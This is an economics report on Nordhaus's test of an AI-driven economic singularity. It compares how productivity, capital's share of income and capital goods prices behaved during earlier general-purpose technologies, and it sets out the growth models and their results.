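# Productivity, Capital's Share and Capital Goods Prices: Whether Past Technologies Moved Them as an AI Growth Acceleration Would

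## The question and the measures it needs

Economists track technology's effect on an economy with a few long statistical series. Three matter for the debate about artificial intelligence and growth: productivity growth, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the price of capital goods, meaning the machines, buildings and software that firms use to produce other things. In some growth models, when AI sharply accelerates growth, productivity growth rises, capital's share of income grows, and the price of capital goods falls at an increasing pace, all at about the same time.

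The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built one such model and drew from it a set of tests, which he hoped would let economists keep "a running scoreboard" of whether growth was taking off. Interpreting the results requires knowing how the same series behaved when earlier technologies spread. Steam, electricity and computing each changed how most of the economy worked. This report asks whether, in any of those cases, faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and faster-falling capital goods prices arrived in the same period, a pattern it calls co-movement. If they did, their absence today would be some evidence that growth is not taking off. If they did not, either a technology can transform an economy without producing this pattern, or none of the three technologies brought the kind of acceleration that the models describe.

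### A higher level and a faster rate

A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output. Many inventions give something smaller, a one-time gain, after which output stands higher than it otherwise would but grows at the old pace. While the gain is still arriving, the two look alike. Take an economy with an output of 100 that would otherwise grow by 2% a year:

- With a one-time gain of 10%, spread over ten years, output reaches 134 after ten years and 296 after fifty.
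- With a lasting rise in growth from 2% to 3%, output reaches 134 after ten years and 438 after fifty.

Ten years of data are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the economy with the one-time gain also grows at almost exactly 3% a year during its first decade. The difference appears only when its growth falls back to 2%. One good decade for productivity is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration, and the duration of faster growth matters as much as its rate.

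### What makes a technology general-purpose

Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples of a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its usual form in 1995, with three criteria that Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate briefly:

1. Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors.
2. Improvement: it gets better over time, and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
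3. Innovation spawning: it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

Steam meets the first criterion almost by luck. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001) point out in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that a rotating shaft turned out to be able to do an enormous range of jobs, from pumping to sewing, which few people would have guessed beforehand. By contrast, hybrid corn, an example that Jovanovic and Rousseau take from the economist Zvi Griliches, hardly spread beyond farming, although it spawned further inventions because it was a method of breeding better corn for each locality.

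Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet each of the criteria to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from others only in how fully it meets them. Innovation spawning is also hard to verify. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg looked for evidence that the Corliss engine, an efficient American steam engine of the late nineteenth century, had prompted improvements in the industries that used it. They found assertions that it had, but no "smoking gun", and rested their case instead on the move of factories from remote riversides into cities.

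The theory of general-purpose technologies depends mostly on innovation in the industries that use them. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, a better engine or chip makes research more productive in the industries that use it, their inventions raise demand for engines or chips, and that demand funds the next round of improvement. This loop works against the usual diminishing returns to research. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that AI is a general-purpose technology but call it an open question whether it is a new one. The answer affects how to read today's figures. If AI is a continuation of computing, they come from a late stage of an era that began half a century ago. If it is a technology of its own, they come from an early stage, and the fair comparison is with the first years of electricity.

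### Dating the episodes

The electricity era could plausibly start at several dates. Thomas Edison invented the incandescent bulb in 1879, his Pearl Street power station opened in New York in 1882, and the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up in 1894. The computer era is just as hard to date, since a mainframe predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election nearly two decades before the first microprocessor. Moving the start of an era by ten or twenty years changes which years of growth fall inside it and which fall before it.

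Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of an era to when the technology reaches one percent diffusion in the median sector. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and households after it first becomes usable. For electricity, they ranked 15 manufacturing sectors by the share of their horsepower that came from electric motors, and estimated from figures for 1890 and 1900 that the median sector reached one percent in about 1894. For computing, they ranked 62 sectors by the share of computer equipment and software in their capital stock, which gave 1971, also the year of Intel's first microprocessor. Using the median keeps a few early-adopting sectors from setting the date. By 1975, six of the 62 already had shares above 5%, while some others did not adopt the technology in earnest until after 1985.

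By their rule, an era ends when the diffusion curve flattens. This happened in about 1929 for electrification and had not yet happened for computing by 2003, the last year of their data.

They defend one percent only as a common threshold, not as the right one. Even so, it is not the same measure in every case, because one percent of factory horsepower is a different quantity from one percent of the whole capital stock. The electricity date applies only to manufacturing. Other choices give somewhat different years. Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, for example, compares British steam in 1780–1860 with American electricity in 1899–1929 and American information technology in 1974–2000.

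The rule can't date the start of steam, because the sector figures that Jovanovic and Rousseau use for it begin in 1899, when American factories were already giving up steam, so the evidence for its beginnings comes from elsewhere. James Watt patented his improved engine in Britain in 1769, but the horsepower estimates in Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, put steam at only 35,000 horsepower in 1800, against 120,000 for water. In 1830 steam and water each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam supplied about two million horsepower, and by 1907 nearly ten million.

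The United States had better rivers for water power and adopted steam later, with steam overtaking water only in the 1860s. *Steam Power, Establishment Size, and Labor Productivity Growth in Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing* (Atack, Bateman and Margo, 2007) dates the main spread of steam to 1850–1880, when the share of manufacturing workers in plants that used it rose from about 18% to 51%.

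*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which follows American flour and lumber mills through four censuses, partly explains why steam power spread so slowly. Small new mills kept choosing water, which had lower fixed costs, and once they had spent money on dams and wheels they were reluctant to switch. Old mills that kept their waterwheels cannot explain the delay, since only 2% of the mills active in 1880 had existed in 1850. A technology can therefore be usable, and improving, for decades before most firms have a reason to buy it.

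| Episode | Start | End | What the dates rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent of 1769; level with water power in 1830 | Still expanding in 1907 | Horsepower estimates in Crafts |
| Steam, United States | About 1850 | About 1899 | Workers in steam-using plants, from Atack and colleagues; the fall in net adoption, from Jovanovic and Rousseau |
| Electrification, United States | 1894 | About 1929 | One percent rule and flattening curve, from Jovanovic and Rousseau |
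| Computing, United States | 1971 | Still spreading in 2003 | The same rule |

### Productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics computes it as the quantity of goods and services produced, after removing inflation, divided by hours of work. It can rise because techniques improve, but also because workers are better trained or simply have more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP, also called multifactor productivity) is an attempt to isolate the improvement that more capital and more labour do not account for. Economists get it by subtraction:

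$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $A$ the level of TFP, and each fraction is a growth rate. The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are capital's and labour's shares of income, which add up to one. Using income shares as weights assumes that competition makes each input earn what it adds to output. If capital earns 40% of income, then 1% more capital should add about 0.4% to output. The output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour is the "Solow residual", named after the economist Robert Solow.

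The American figures for 2025 show the arithmetic. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output of private businesses outside farming grew by 2.6%, capital input by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. The bureau puts the growth of the two inputs combined at 1.7%, which implies a weight on capital of roughly 0.38:

$$0.38 \times 2.7 + 0.62 \times 1.1 \approx 1.7 \qquad\qquad 2.6 - 1.7 = 0.9$$

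The published figure for TFP growth is 0.8%, a difference small enough for rounding to explain.

Subtracting labour growth from output growth turns the same identity into a statement about labour productivity:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - \frac{\Delta L}{L} = s_K\left(\frac{\Delta K}{K} - \frac{\Delta L}{L}\right) + \frac{\Delta A}{A}$$

The term in brackets is the growth of capital per unit of labour, called capital deepening. Labour productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, so about 1.4 points came from capital deepening and from changes in the make-up of the workforce, which the bureau counts as part of labour input.

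Crafts measures a technology's contribution to growth with a method that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel developed for information technology. The method credits the technology with the capital deepening that occurs when firms buy the new equipment, and with the TFP growth of the industry that makes it. Gains that spill over elsewhere, as when manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric motors, are counted in the general residual along with every unrelated advance. Crafts cautions that growth accounts measure how much growth came through a technology. Estimating how much slower growth would have been without it is harder, because investors might have put their money into some other kind of capital.

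### The capital share

The capital share, $s_K$ in the identity, is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital as profits, interest and rent, rather than to workers as wages and benefits. It is harder to measure than to define, mainly because of the self-employed. A farmer who owns the farm earns a single income that is partly pay for work and partly a return on land and equipment, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. The further back a series goes, the more farmers and artisans it includes, and the more the result depends on that decision.

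The British growth accounts that Crafts reports cannot show whether steam raised capital's share of income, because they use the same weights, 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, in every period from 1760 to 1913. Constant weights are a common way to handle thin data, and they follow from the textbook production function $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, in which capital's share under competition always equals $\alpha$. Evidence on whether the share rose has to come from separate estimates of wages and profits.

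### The relative price of capital goods

The last series is the price of capital goods relative to another price, usually that of consumer goods. It needs an adjustment for quality. If this year's computer costs $1,000, the same as last year's, but does twice the work, the price of computing has halved. Statisticians often make the correction with hedonic methods, which use the prices of many models to estimate what buyers pay for speed, memory and other features, and then compare prices for the same quality. The choice of method can greatly change the measured fall in prices. Crafts cites figures showing that computer prices fell faster in the American national accounts than in the British ones, by 7.3 percentage points a year in 1979–89 and 8.8 points in 1989–94. The two countries were presumably buying much the same machines, but British statisticians had kept to traditional methods.

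Data for earlier periods are sparser. Jovanovic and Rousseau assembled a series for American equipment prices relative to consumer prices that starts in 1885. From 1947, it uses quality-adjusted estimates by the economist Robert Gordon. They knew of no quality-adjusted series for earlier years, and for 1902–46 they used the average price of electricity as a proxy for the price of equipment. Over most of the electrification era, the series therefore tracks the price of a kilowatt-hour rather than the price of a motor or a lathe and, as they note of electricity prices generally, misses improvements in the motors themselves.

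Steam has no comparable index. Crafts uses the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill, which includes coal and labour as well as interest and depreciation on the engine. The engine's purchase price need not move in step with that cost.

The result also depends on whether capital goods prices are compared with consumer prices or with wages. Over a long period of rising living standards, wages outpace consumer prices, so a machine whose price only keeps up with consumer prices still becomes cheaper relative to a worker. Consumer prices are the natural comparison for a household deciding whether to save or spend, but a firm deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine looks at the wage.

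## Why an acceleration would move the three series together

In Nordhaus's model, firms choose between workers and machines. If machines keep improving, the effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace workers with them, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If replacement is easy, the economy comes to consist mostly of machines that help produce more machines, and its growth rate rises without limit. If replacement is hard, further improvements in machines eventually stop affecting growth.

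### The parts of the model

The model has a single product, which people can either consume or install as capital, and two inputs. One input is information capital, meaning computers, communications equipment, software and related assets. Nordhaus sweeps everything else into the other, which he calls labour. Output is

$$Y = F(AK, L)$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the quality of capital. The product $AK$ is effective capital, which counts a machine twice if it does twice the work. Quality improves at a constant rate $h$, and nothing makes labour any better. People save a constant fraction $s$ of output and spend it on new capital, while a fraction $\delta$ of the old capital wears out each year, so the capital stock grows at the rate

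$$g_K = s\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

Output growth is a weighted sum of the growth of the two inputs, as in the growth accounts:

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(h + g_K) + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

Here $n$ is the growth rate of labour, and the weight $\alpha$ is again capital's share of income.

Higher output allows more investment in capital, which raises output further, while labour growth doesn't depend on output. If $\alpha$ rises, this feedback strengthens because growth depends more on capital and less on labour.

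How $\alpha$ changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using capital. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to that cost, so that each unit of capital becomes about 10% cheaper relative to a worker. If $\sigma = 1.25$, firms use about 12.5% more capital per worker, and their spending on capital rises by about 2.5% relative to the wage bill. If $\sigma = 0.8$, they use only about 8% more capital per worker, and their spending on capital falls by about 2% relative to the wage bill. If $\sigma$ is exactly one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, and spending on capital doesn't change relative to the wage bill.

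### Three values of σ, three futures

A standard production function with a constant $\sigma$ shows where each case leads:

$$Y = \left[a(AK)^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The constant $a$, between zero and one, sets how much weight capital has in production.

When $\sigma$ is below one, $\rho$ is negative, so the capital term, which raises effective capital to the power $\rho$, approaches zero as effective capital grows. Output then approaches a ceiling set by labour alone, much as a bakery with one baker gains little from a tenth oven, however good the oven is. Capital's share tends to zero, output growth falls to $n$, and output per person stops growing.

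That result is too pessimistic because the model leaves out technology that makes labour more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, include this technology as a separate term and estimate that it has grown by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. An economy with $\sigma$ below one can then keep growing steadily at about the rate at which labour improves, although better machines still cannot permanently raise its growth rate.

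When $\sigma$ equals one, the function becomes the textbook form with a constant $\alpha$. If capital outgrows output for a while, output per unit of capital falls and investment slows, so the economy settles where the two grow at the same rate. Setting $g_K = g_Y$ in the growth equation gives

$$g_Y = n + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,h$$

If the capital share is 35%, capital improves by 10% a year and the workforce is constant, growth is 5.4% a year. This is fast by historical standards, but growth does not accelerate.

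When $\sigma$ is above one, $\rho$ is positive and the labour term is the one that becomes negligible. Capital's share tends to one, and output becomes simply proportional to effective capital, $Y = cAK$ for some constant $c$. Output per unit of capital is then $cA$, which rises every year, and the growth rate becomes

$$g_Y = h + s\,cA - \delta$$

The middle term grows at the rate $h$, the rate at which capital improves. If the saving rate is 20%, capital wears out at 5% a year and improves at 10% a year, and output equals half the capital stock, then the middle term starts at 10% (20% of one half) and growth is 10 + 10 − 5 = 15% a year. After about seven years the middle term has doubled to 20% and growth is 25%. After another seven it has doubled again to 40% and growth is 45%.

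In the extreme case where machines and workers are perfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek interpret $A$ as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number is fixed, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If it keeps rising, the stock might double in the first year and triple in the second.

In Nordhaus's limiting case, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any moment, so output does not become infinite on any date. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type I" explosion and get it from the same equation, which describes an economy with fully automated production. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. To get that, they automate research as well, which is a different mechanism.

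The model's fixed saving rate is one of two simplifications that might seem to produce the result, since people who expect to be enormously rich might stop saving. When Trammell and Korinek let people choose how much to save, they find that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they grow richer.

The other, which matters more, is the absence of land and other natural resources. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed resource that earns 5% of income, growth no longer rises forever. It settles at the rate of general technical progress divided by the income share of the inputs that cannot accumulate, which are labour and land before automation and land alone afterwards. In their example, capital's share rises from 33% to 95%. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% a year to 20%.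 So even with a fixed resource, capital's share would rise sharply as growth climbed to 20% a year, the rate Nordhaus uses to date an economic singularity.

### Seventy years to the explosion

Nordhaus found the case with $\sigma$ above one surprising enough to check numerically. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set $\sigma$ at 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share passed 80%.

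In the growth equation, better capital at that point contributes 0.8 × 10 = 8 percentage points of growth a year. The other 12 points have to come from having more capital, so the stock must be growing by 15% a year. At a capital share of 35%, the same yearly improvement contributes only 3.5 points. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates here although the rate of innovation never changes. Capital improves by 10% a year throughout, but production comes to depend more on it.

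Even 3.5 points is more than the whole of American labour productivity growth in 2025. The simulated economy grows fast from the start because all of its capital improves as quickly as computers do. If capital improved more slowly, the growth explosion would still come, but Nordhaus notes that it would take much longer.

In year 80 of the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year. The production function implies that, with a constant workforce, wages grow at $1/\sigma$ times the rate of output, or four-fifths of it when $\sigma$ is 1.25. When output grows by 20% a year, wages grow by about 16%. Workers become rich, but their share of income shrinks because output grows faster than wages.

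By the same arithmetic, capital's share rises slowly compared with output. Output per worker has to reach 3.7 times its starting level for capital's share to go from 35% to 50%, and about 360 times for the share to reach 80%. A society on this path would therefore be several times richer before its capital share looked extraordinary.

Other models are less favourable to workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which includes ordinary physical capital alongside AI capital, a 10% increase in the stock of AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, so labour's share falls by about 1% (not one percentage point). If AI capital and labour were much closer substitutes, with $\sigma$ above about 3, wages in that model would fall.

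### Why capital goods should get cheaper ever faster

In the simple model, one unit of output always buys one new machine, and each year's machine does 10% more work than the last. The quality-adjusted price of capital therefore falls by a steady 10% a year relative to consumer prices, both before and during the explosion. An accelerating decline needs another cause, and there are two candidates.

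Relative to wages, capital gets cheaper at 10% a year plus the growth rate of real wages. That is about 14% a year when real wages grow 4% and about 26% when they grow 16%. This acceleration follows directly from the acceleration in output, so it would not be an early sign of the boom.

The other is the mix of capital. Firms own warehouses and trucks as well as servers. Suppose the price of information capital falls by 10% a year relative to consumer prices and the relative price of other capital stays the same. The average price of capital goods then falls by 1% a year when information capital makes up a tenth of all capital by value, and by 5% when it makes up half. The average therefore falls faster as information capital's share grows, even though no single kind of capital is getting cheaper any faster.

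When computers halve in price, the mix of capital spending shifts toward them only if firms buy more than twice as many. Nordhaus's general condition is that the quantity of information capital has to rise faster than its relative price falls. If it rises more slowly, the fastest-improving capital becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total, and the average price decline slows. The prediction that capital goods prices will fall ever faster relative to consumer goods therefore depends on a second elasticity, between information capital and other inputs, also being above one.

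There is also a difference between the price of buying a machine and the cost of using it for a year. Firms substitute on the basis of the yearly cost, which economists call the rental price or user cost, even for equipment that they own:

$$\text{rental price} = \text{purchase price} \times (\text{interest} + \text{wear} + \text{yearly fall in price})$$

The last term measures the owner's loss when next year's equivalent machine is cheaper. With interest at 5%, wear at 15% and prices falling by 10% a year, a $10,000 server costs $3,000 a year to use. If prices suddenly start falling by 20% a year, the yearly cost of a $10,000 server rises to $4,000. A faster price decline can therefore make capital more expensive to use at first, although the faster fall in purchase prices outweighs this over time.

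As long as the terms in brackets stay constant, the rental price and the purchase price fall at the same rate. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, rely on this to measure the cost of AI capital from the prices of AI services, since most firms rent AI through the cloud and never see a purchase price. A growth explosion would change those terms. Trammell and Korinek have the interest rate rising with the return on capital, which seems right. Nordhaus remarks that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, but his equations imply that they would rise, because each unit of capital produces more every year and nearly all of what it produces goes to its owner.

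Higher interest rates keep the rental price of capital from falling as fast as its purchase price. In the limiting case, where output is proportional to effective capital, each unit of effective capital earns a constant amount of output, so its rental price stops falling relative to consumer goods while its purchase price keeps falling by 10% a year. Capital still becomes cheaper to use relative to labour, but only because wages are rising.

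### From cheaper capital to a larger share

The definition of $\sigma$ leads directly to a formula for capital's share. Let $w$ be the wage and $r$ the rental price of a unit of effective capital. When $w/r$ rises by 1%, firms raise effective capital per worker by $\sigma$%, but each unit costs 1% less relative to a worker. Spending on capital relative to labour therefore changes by $(\sigma - 1)$%. In logarithms,

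$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}}\right) = \text{constant} + (\sigma - 1)\,\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)$$

Bontadini and colleagues derive this relation for AI capital and labour, and use AI capital's share of income as one of two indicators of how far AI has spread. The relation makes the link between prices and shares easy to quantify.

Suppose that capital's share starts at 35% and has to reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation. The left-hand side has to rise by

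$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 2.0$$

With $\sigma = 1.25$, the logarithm of $w/r$ has to rise by four times as much, or about 8.0, which is a 3,000-fold fall in the cost of using capital relative to wages. If that relative cost falls at 10% a year, continuously compounded, this takes about 80 years. At 1.5% a year, it takes about 535 years.

The required change is so large because $\sigma$ is only slightly above one. The factor of four accounts for three-quarters of Nordhaus's safety margin. With $\sigma = 1.5$ the factor is two, and the change takes 40 years at 10% a year. The table shows what capital's share would be after 80 years for different values of $\sigma$, starting from 35%.

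| σ | Capital gets 1.5% a year cheaper relative to wages | Capital gets 10% a year cheaper relative to wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 1.25 | 42% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 97% |

If $\sigma = 0.8$, the 3,000-fold fall in capital goods prices that would raise capital's share of income to 80% with a higher $\sigma$ lowers it to about 10%. Rapidly falling prices therefore don't indicate an approaching explosion unless $\sigma$ is known to be above one, and some estimates for whole economies are above one while others are below.

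Over shorter periods, the differences can be small enough to miss. With $\sigma = 1.25$ and capital getting 10% a year cheaper relative to wages, capital's share rises from 35% to about 41% in a decade, which should be visible in national statistics. If capital gets cheaper by 1.5% a year instead, the share rises by less than one percentage point over the decade, and an ordinary recession or a change in how statisticians treat the self-employed could easily hide the increase.

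The formula also assumes that the technology changes only the quality of capital. An invention that lets machines do tasks only people could do before raises the weight $a$ in the production function, so capital's share can rise even if $w/r$ does not change and $\sigma$ is below one. But the share can also respond with a delay. Bontadini and colleagues argue that firms have to redesign their processes and retrain their staff before they can use AI capital productively, so during the transition the observed share understates the eventual response to a lower price.

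### Substitution among consumer goods

So far, the substitution has taken place in production. Nordhaus also asks what happens if consumers are the ones who substitute, by shifting their spending towards goods that are getting cheaper. He imagines an economy that makes two goods, information and handicrafts, from one common input. Productivity grows at a rate $h_1$ in information and at a lower rate $h_2$ in handicrafts. With spending shares $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, consumption per unit of input grows at

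$$g_C = \theta_1 h_1 + \theta_2 h_2$$

and the ratio $\theta_1/\theta_2$ grows at the rate $(\sigma_C - 1)(h_1 - h_2)$, where $\sigma_C$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods.

If $\sigma_C$ is below one, people spend a growing share of their money on handicrafts and growth slows towards $h_2$. This is the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described, in which the sectors that improve slowest come to dominate the economy. If $\sigma_C$ is above one, spending shifts towards information and growth speeds up. But growth is a weighted average of $h_1$ and $h_2$, so it can never exceed $h_1$. If productivity in information grows by 10% a year, for example, growth rises towards 10%.

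The speed-up is also slow. In Nordhaus's example based on computers, $\sigma_C$ is 1.25, the productivity gap is 10 percentage points a year and information starts at 2% of spending. After a decade, its share is 2.6% and growth is about 0.06 percentage points higher. At that pace, information would take roughly 155 years to reach half of all spending.

The demand side lacks the feedback loop through investment. People who switch to cheaper information consume more of it, but their purchases do not add to the common input from which the economy makes everything. In the production model, the thing that gets cheaper is itself an input, and the economy can use its extra output to make more of it. A consumer-led acceleration would make consumption grow faster, but nothing in the mechanism would raise capital's share.

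Trammell and Korinek describe a hybrid of the two cases that produces very fast growth without a rising capital share. Machines build machines without labour, while consumer goods still need both machines and workers, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. If capital earns a third of income in the consumer sector and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10% a year and labour's share doesn't change. Capital goods would still become cheaper relative to consumer goods, by about 20% a year with these numbers. They set the case aside because it needs the elasticity to be exactly one, but they also see it as an extreme version of a familiar pattern, in which manufacturing has used more and more capital in recent decades while demand for workers in consumer services has stayed high.

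## Nordhaus's tests and what they found

Nordhaus looked for these predicted changes in American data. He released a first draft in September 2015 and a revision in January 2017, and published the article in 2021. The 2015 draft had one test of consumer spending and six of production. In the revision, he dropped the production tests on capital goods prices and wages, moved their figures to an appendix, and added tests of the elasticity of substitution and of mismeasured productivity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that follows signs of AI-driven growth, lists the revision's six production tests for the 2021 article.

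| Test | Result in the 2015 draft | Result in the 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift spending to fast-improving goods | Negative | Negative, reported separately |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, about 100 years away | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital goods prices fall ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Negative |
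| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, over 100 years away | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | Negative | Dropped |
| σ between capital and labour is above one | Not on the list | Ambiguous |
| Mismeasurement hides productivity growth | Discussed, not on the list | Negative |

The years in the table are the time until growth passes 20% a year. The results on capital probably weren't updated much for publication in 2021. In the replication package, Nordhaus's *Data and Code* (2021), the spreadsheet of capital stocks is dated June 2014, although some of the productivity files are from 2019.

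### Consumer spending and productivity

For the consumer test, Nordhaus compared changes in the relative prices of up to 90 categories of American spending since 1929 with changes in their shares of the total. With all periods pooled, a 1% fall in a category's relative price went with a 0.19% fall in its share, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.8. In 1990–2013 the relationship ran the other way, but too weakly to rule out chance. Either way, the effect on growth was tiny. In the 2015 draft, Nordhaus estimated that shifting spending lowered annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points for a group of well-measured industries, nearly all of it because of gasoline.

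TFP growth did not accelerate. In the 2015 draft, it averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014 and very slightly less after 1990. The 2017 revision uses a longer series, by decade, in which growth was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014. Nordhaus considers faster productivity growth the model's most important prediction but a poor diagnostic, because productivity growth can rise for many other reasons.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was surging and that official statistics were missing it. The mismeasurement test in the 2017 revision addresses this argument. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, they also underestimate the airline's inputs, and the missing improvement appears as unusually fast TFP growth at the airline. Nordhaus therefore looked for fast or accelerating TFP growth outside the industries that make information technology.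 He found no general pattern of it in 1987–2014. TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics, but by only 2.7% in air transport, the next-fastest industry. Even in computers and electronics, TFP growth slowed from 11.0% a year before 2000 to 4.5% afterwards.

This test cannot detect gains that go straight to consumers, so Nordhaus made a rough calculation for those. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP, and he assumed that statisticians were underestimating productivity growth in those products by at most 10% a year. He concluded that the error in aggregate productivity growth would be at most 0.025% a year. That is an arithmetic slip, since 2.5% of 10% is 0.25%. An error of 0.25% a year would equal a quarter of measured TFP growth in 2000–2014, but it would not amount to an acceleration unless the error was itself growing quickly.

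### Capital's share and σ

Capital's share of income was one of the two tests with a positive result. Nordhaus measured it as all income other than labour compensation, so it includes depreciation, housing income and part of what the self-employed earn. He thought the measured increase was probably an upper bound. In both versions, the whole-economy share trends upward by 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years.

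For businesses outside farming, the corresponding estimate is 0.42 points a year. However, this is the change from an earlier downward trend of 0.10 points a year, so the net rise would be about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, capital's share would take well over a century to reach 80%.

A rising capital share is evidence for the model's mechanism only if cheaper capital caused the rise, which requires σ to be above one. The 2017 revision estimates σ from data on American nonfarm businesses for 1948–2014. The estimate is 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if technology can steadily favour one of them. When the period is split in 1965, the estimates for the later years still fall on either side of one, at 1.19 and 0.83 respectively.

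When capital's share and capital per worker rise together, the reason may be that firms can easily substitute capital for labor, or that new technology is taking over work that people used to do. The data cannot easily separate these two explanations. Nordhaus writes that on the ease of substitution "the data speak softly if at all", and he scores the test as ambiguous.

### Capital goods prices and wages

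Only the 2015 draft includes the price test. Nordhaus compared wages with the price of all private fixed assets, which include housing as well as business buildings, equipment and software. The decline in that price relative to wages had slowed to a third of its earlier pace, and none of the narrower categories he charted was getting cheaper faster after 2000 than in the 1990s.

The draft's wage figures help explain the slowdown. They are adjusted for the price of output, so we can find the change in capital goods prices relative to output prices by taking wage growth and subtracting the fall in capital goods prices relative to wages.

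| Period | Fall in capital goods prices relative to wages, per year | Growth of real wages, per year | Implied change in capital goods prices relative to output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 1.4% | 1.8% | +0.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5% | 2.0% | +0.5% |
| 2000–2012 (wages to 2013) | 0.5% | 1.1% | +0.6% |

Capital goods as a whole got slightly more expensive relative to output in each of these periods, and their price fell relative to wages only because wages were rising. With the draft's other wage series, for private business, the implied increase relative to output is about 1% a year, again with little change between periods. So the decline relative to wages slowed after 2000 almost entirely because wage growth slowed. The draft counts slower wage growth as a separate negative result, so two of its five negative results largely reflect the same slowdown in wage growth.

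The collapse in computer prices could barely move the overall price of capital goods, because computers and their accessories made up 0.5% of the value of private fixed assets in 2012. Equipment as a whole made up 15.7%, and intellectual property, including software, made up 6.4%. The other 78% was structures, mostly houses, offices and factories.

### Information capital

The other positive result was the growing share of information capital in the total. Both versions measure it by current value:

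| Share of all private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 1.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Intellectual property products | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% |
| Both together | 4.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% |

Most of the increase came before 1990. From 1990 to 2012, the share of equipment fell by 0.8 percentage points, which Nordhaus found surprising, while the share of intellectual property rose by 1.8 points, for a net gain of one point. More than half of the intellectual property in 2012 was research and development on any subject, and software made up 1.6% of all fixed assets. A narrower definition of information capital would make the test less favourable.

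The 2017 revision also estimates how strongly firms responded to falling prices for particular kinds of capital. For computers, the elasticity was 1.33 in 1965–1989, 1.05 in 1989–2000 and 0.60 in 2000–2015. Average capital goods prices can fall at an accelerating rate only if the elasticity is above one. After 2000 the elasticity for computers was below one, and computers became a smaller part of the capital stock as they got cheaper. The elasticity for software was still above one, at 1.25.

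### The capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is the size of the capital stock divided by a year's output. Nordhaus expected it to rise ever faster during a growth acceleration. Adjusted for quality, the ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012, so he scored the test as negative. This is the weakest test on the list, because his own model does not predict an ever-faster rise.

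Trammell and Korinek write the production function in units that make the constant weights disappear. Capital's share of income is then

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{AK}{Y}\right)^{\rho}$$

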